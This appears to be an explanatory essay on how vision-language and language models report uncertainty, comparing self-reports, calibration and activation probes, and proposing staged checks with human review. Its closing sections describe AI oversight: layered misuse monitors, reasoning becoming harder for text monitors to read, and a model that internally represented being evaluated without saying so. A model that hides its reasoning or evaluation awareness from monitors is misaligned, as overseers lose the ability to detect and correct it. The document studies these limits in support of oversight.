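*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* argues that a model that writes "I'm 95% sure" is giving testimony, which we should judge as we judge a witness's. It calls it a category error to treat stated confidence as an instrument reading and judge it by its calibration, as we have so far in this comparison.

A good witness gives reasons whose strength matches their confidence, and responds to defeaters, which are facts that undermine those reasons. Suppose a model reads a speed limit of 80 from a photograph and says it is 95% sure. If we point out that mud covers part of the first digit, its confidence should fall. If we only ask "Are you really sure?", its confidence should stay about the same, because the question adds no information about the sign. For models that process images, the paper adds that the model's statements should fit the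 image.

The paper illustrates this with 30 image-classification items given to Claude Sonnet 4.6, some of them noisy or partly covered. The model gave specific reasons based on what it saw and could describe the evidence getting weaker, but its confidence stayed near the top of the scale when the image was slightly degraded. Thirty items are too few to show how common this failure is.

There is also evidence against the instrument view. In *Don't Ask*, eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters rated states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 during a conversation, and probes tracked the same states before and after the request for a rating. Where rating and probe were clearly related, the probe explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when read before the request, but 13.6% when read after it. The request itself shifted the probe's score by about three standard deviations,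 so the ratings mostly reflected a state that the request had helped to create.

A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as much, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. Confidence may behave differently. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 evaluates its answer before it is asked for a rating, so its report could reflect that earlier evaluation. But asking can still affect what a model does. In I-CALM, GPT-5 mini answered more than twice as many questions when the prompt also asked for its confidence.

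"Category error" is too strong, though. Courts and employers judge witnesses by their past accuracy as well as their reasons. Calibration would also have exposed Claude's overconfidence, as the paper accepts. The tests for good testimony are measurements too. For example, an operator can show a model the same image with and without mud on the sign and record how far its confidence falls.

An operator setting a threshold for thousands of answers needs to know how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reasons behind the scores hardly matter. A person reviewing one escalated case learns little from "85%" but may learn a lot from "the date comes from a caption I could only partly read", because they can check it against the caption. They do have to check, since a model can invent a convincing reason as easily as a convincing answer.

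### Combining self-report with internal signals

Self-reports are easy to obtain and read, and they are the only trigger that can also identify what is missing. A probe might give a tax question a score of 0.91 for missing information, but a person couldn't tell from that score what to find out. If the model instead writes that it needs to know which country the user lives in, the person can ask the user.

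Yona and colleagues argue that in agents, awareness of uncertainty would become the "control layer" that determines when the agent searches and how far it trusts the results. They compare this to trusting a doctor, who doesn't have to know everything but should be able to tell a diagnosis from a hypothesis. The argument depends on the model's uncertainty being both accurate and connected to its actions, and most of the models in these experiments fall short on at least one count.

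A sensible compromise is to use an internal signal to decide when to stop and let the model explain why. The system withholds an answer when its token probability or probe score is too low, then asks the model what information would settle the question. It sends the model's reply and the score to the user or a reviewer. A wrong explanation wastes some of the reviewer's time, but it can't cause a bad answer to be released.

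Combining signals in stages also saves money. Taking ten extra samples for each of 1,000 questions means generating 10,000 extra answers. Using token probabilities to select the 200 most doubtful questions, and sampling only those, reduces this to 2,000. However, any error that passes the first stage skips the second. A person can estimate how many such errors there are by checking a random sample of the released answers. The sample has to be reasonably large, since two errors in 40 answers are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 17%.

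AI companies already layer their checks in this way to detect misuse and dangerous behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, the checks Google runs while Gemini 4 Argon is in use include several kinds of classifier, probes on the activations and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

Anthropic is putting more effort into work on internal signals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

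One of Anthropic's methods gives internal signals some of the readability of self-reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A description gets a high reward only if it contains enough information for the reconstruction. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

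Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors look for misaligned behaviour, and factual errors may be easier or harder to detect. Still, if Anthropic doesn't rely mainly on internal monitors despite having full access to its own models, an operator with a probe trained on a few hundred questions shouldn't either. Human review is probably most informative when the signals disagree, such as when the probe flags an answer that the model rates as certain. Each case the reviewer resolves also provides a labelled example for refitting the threshold.
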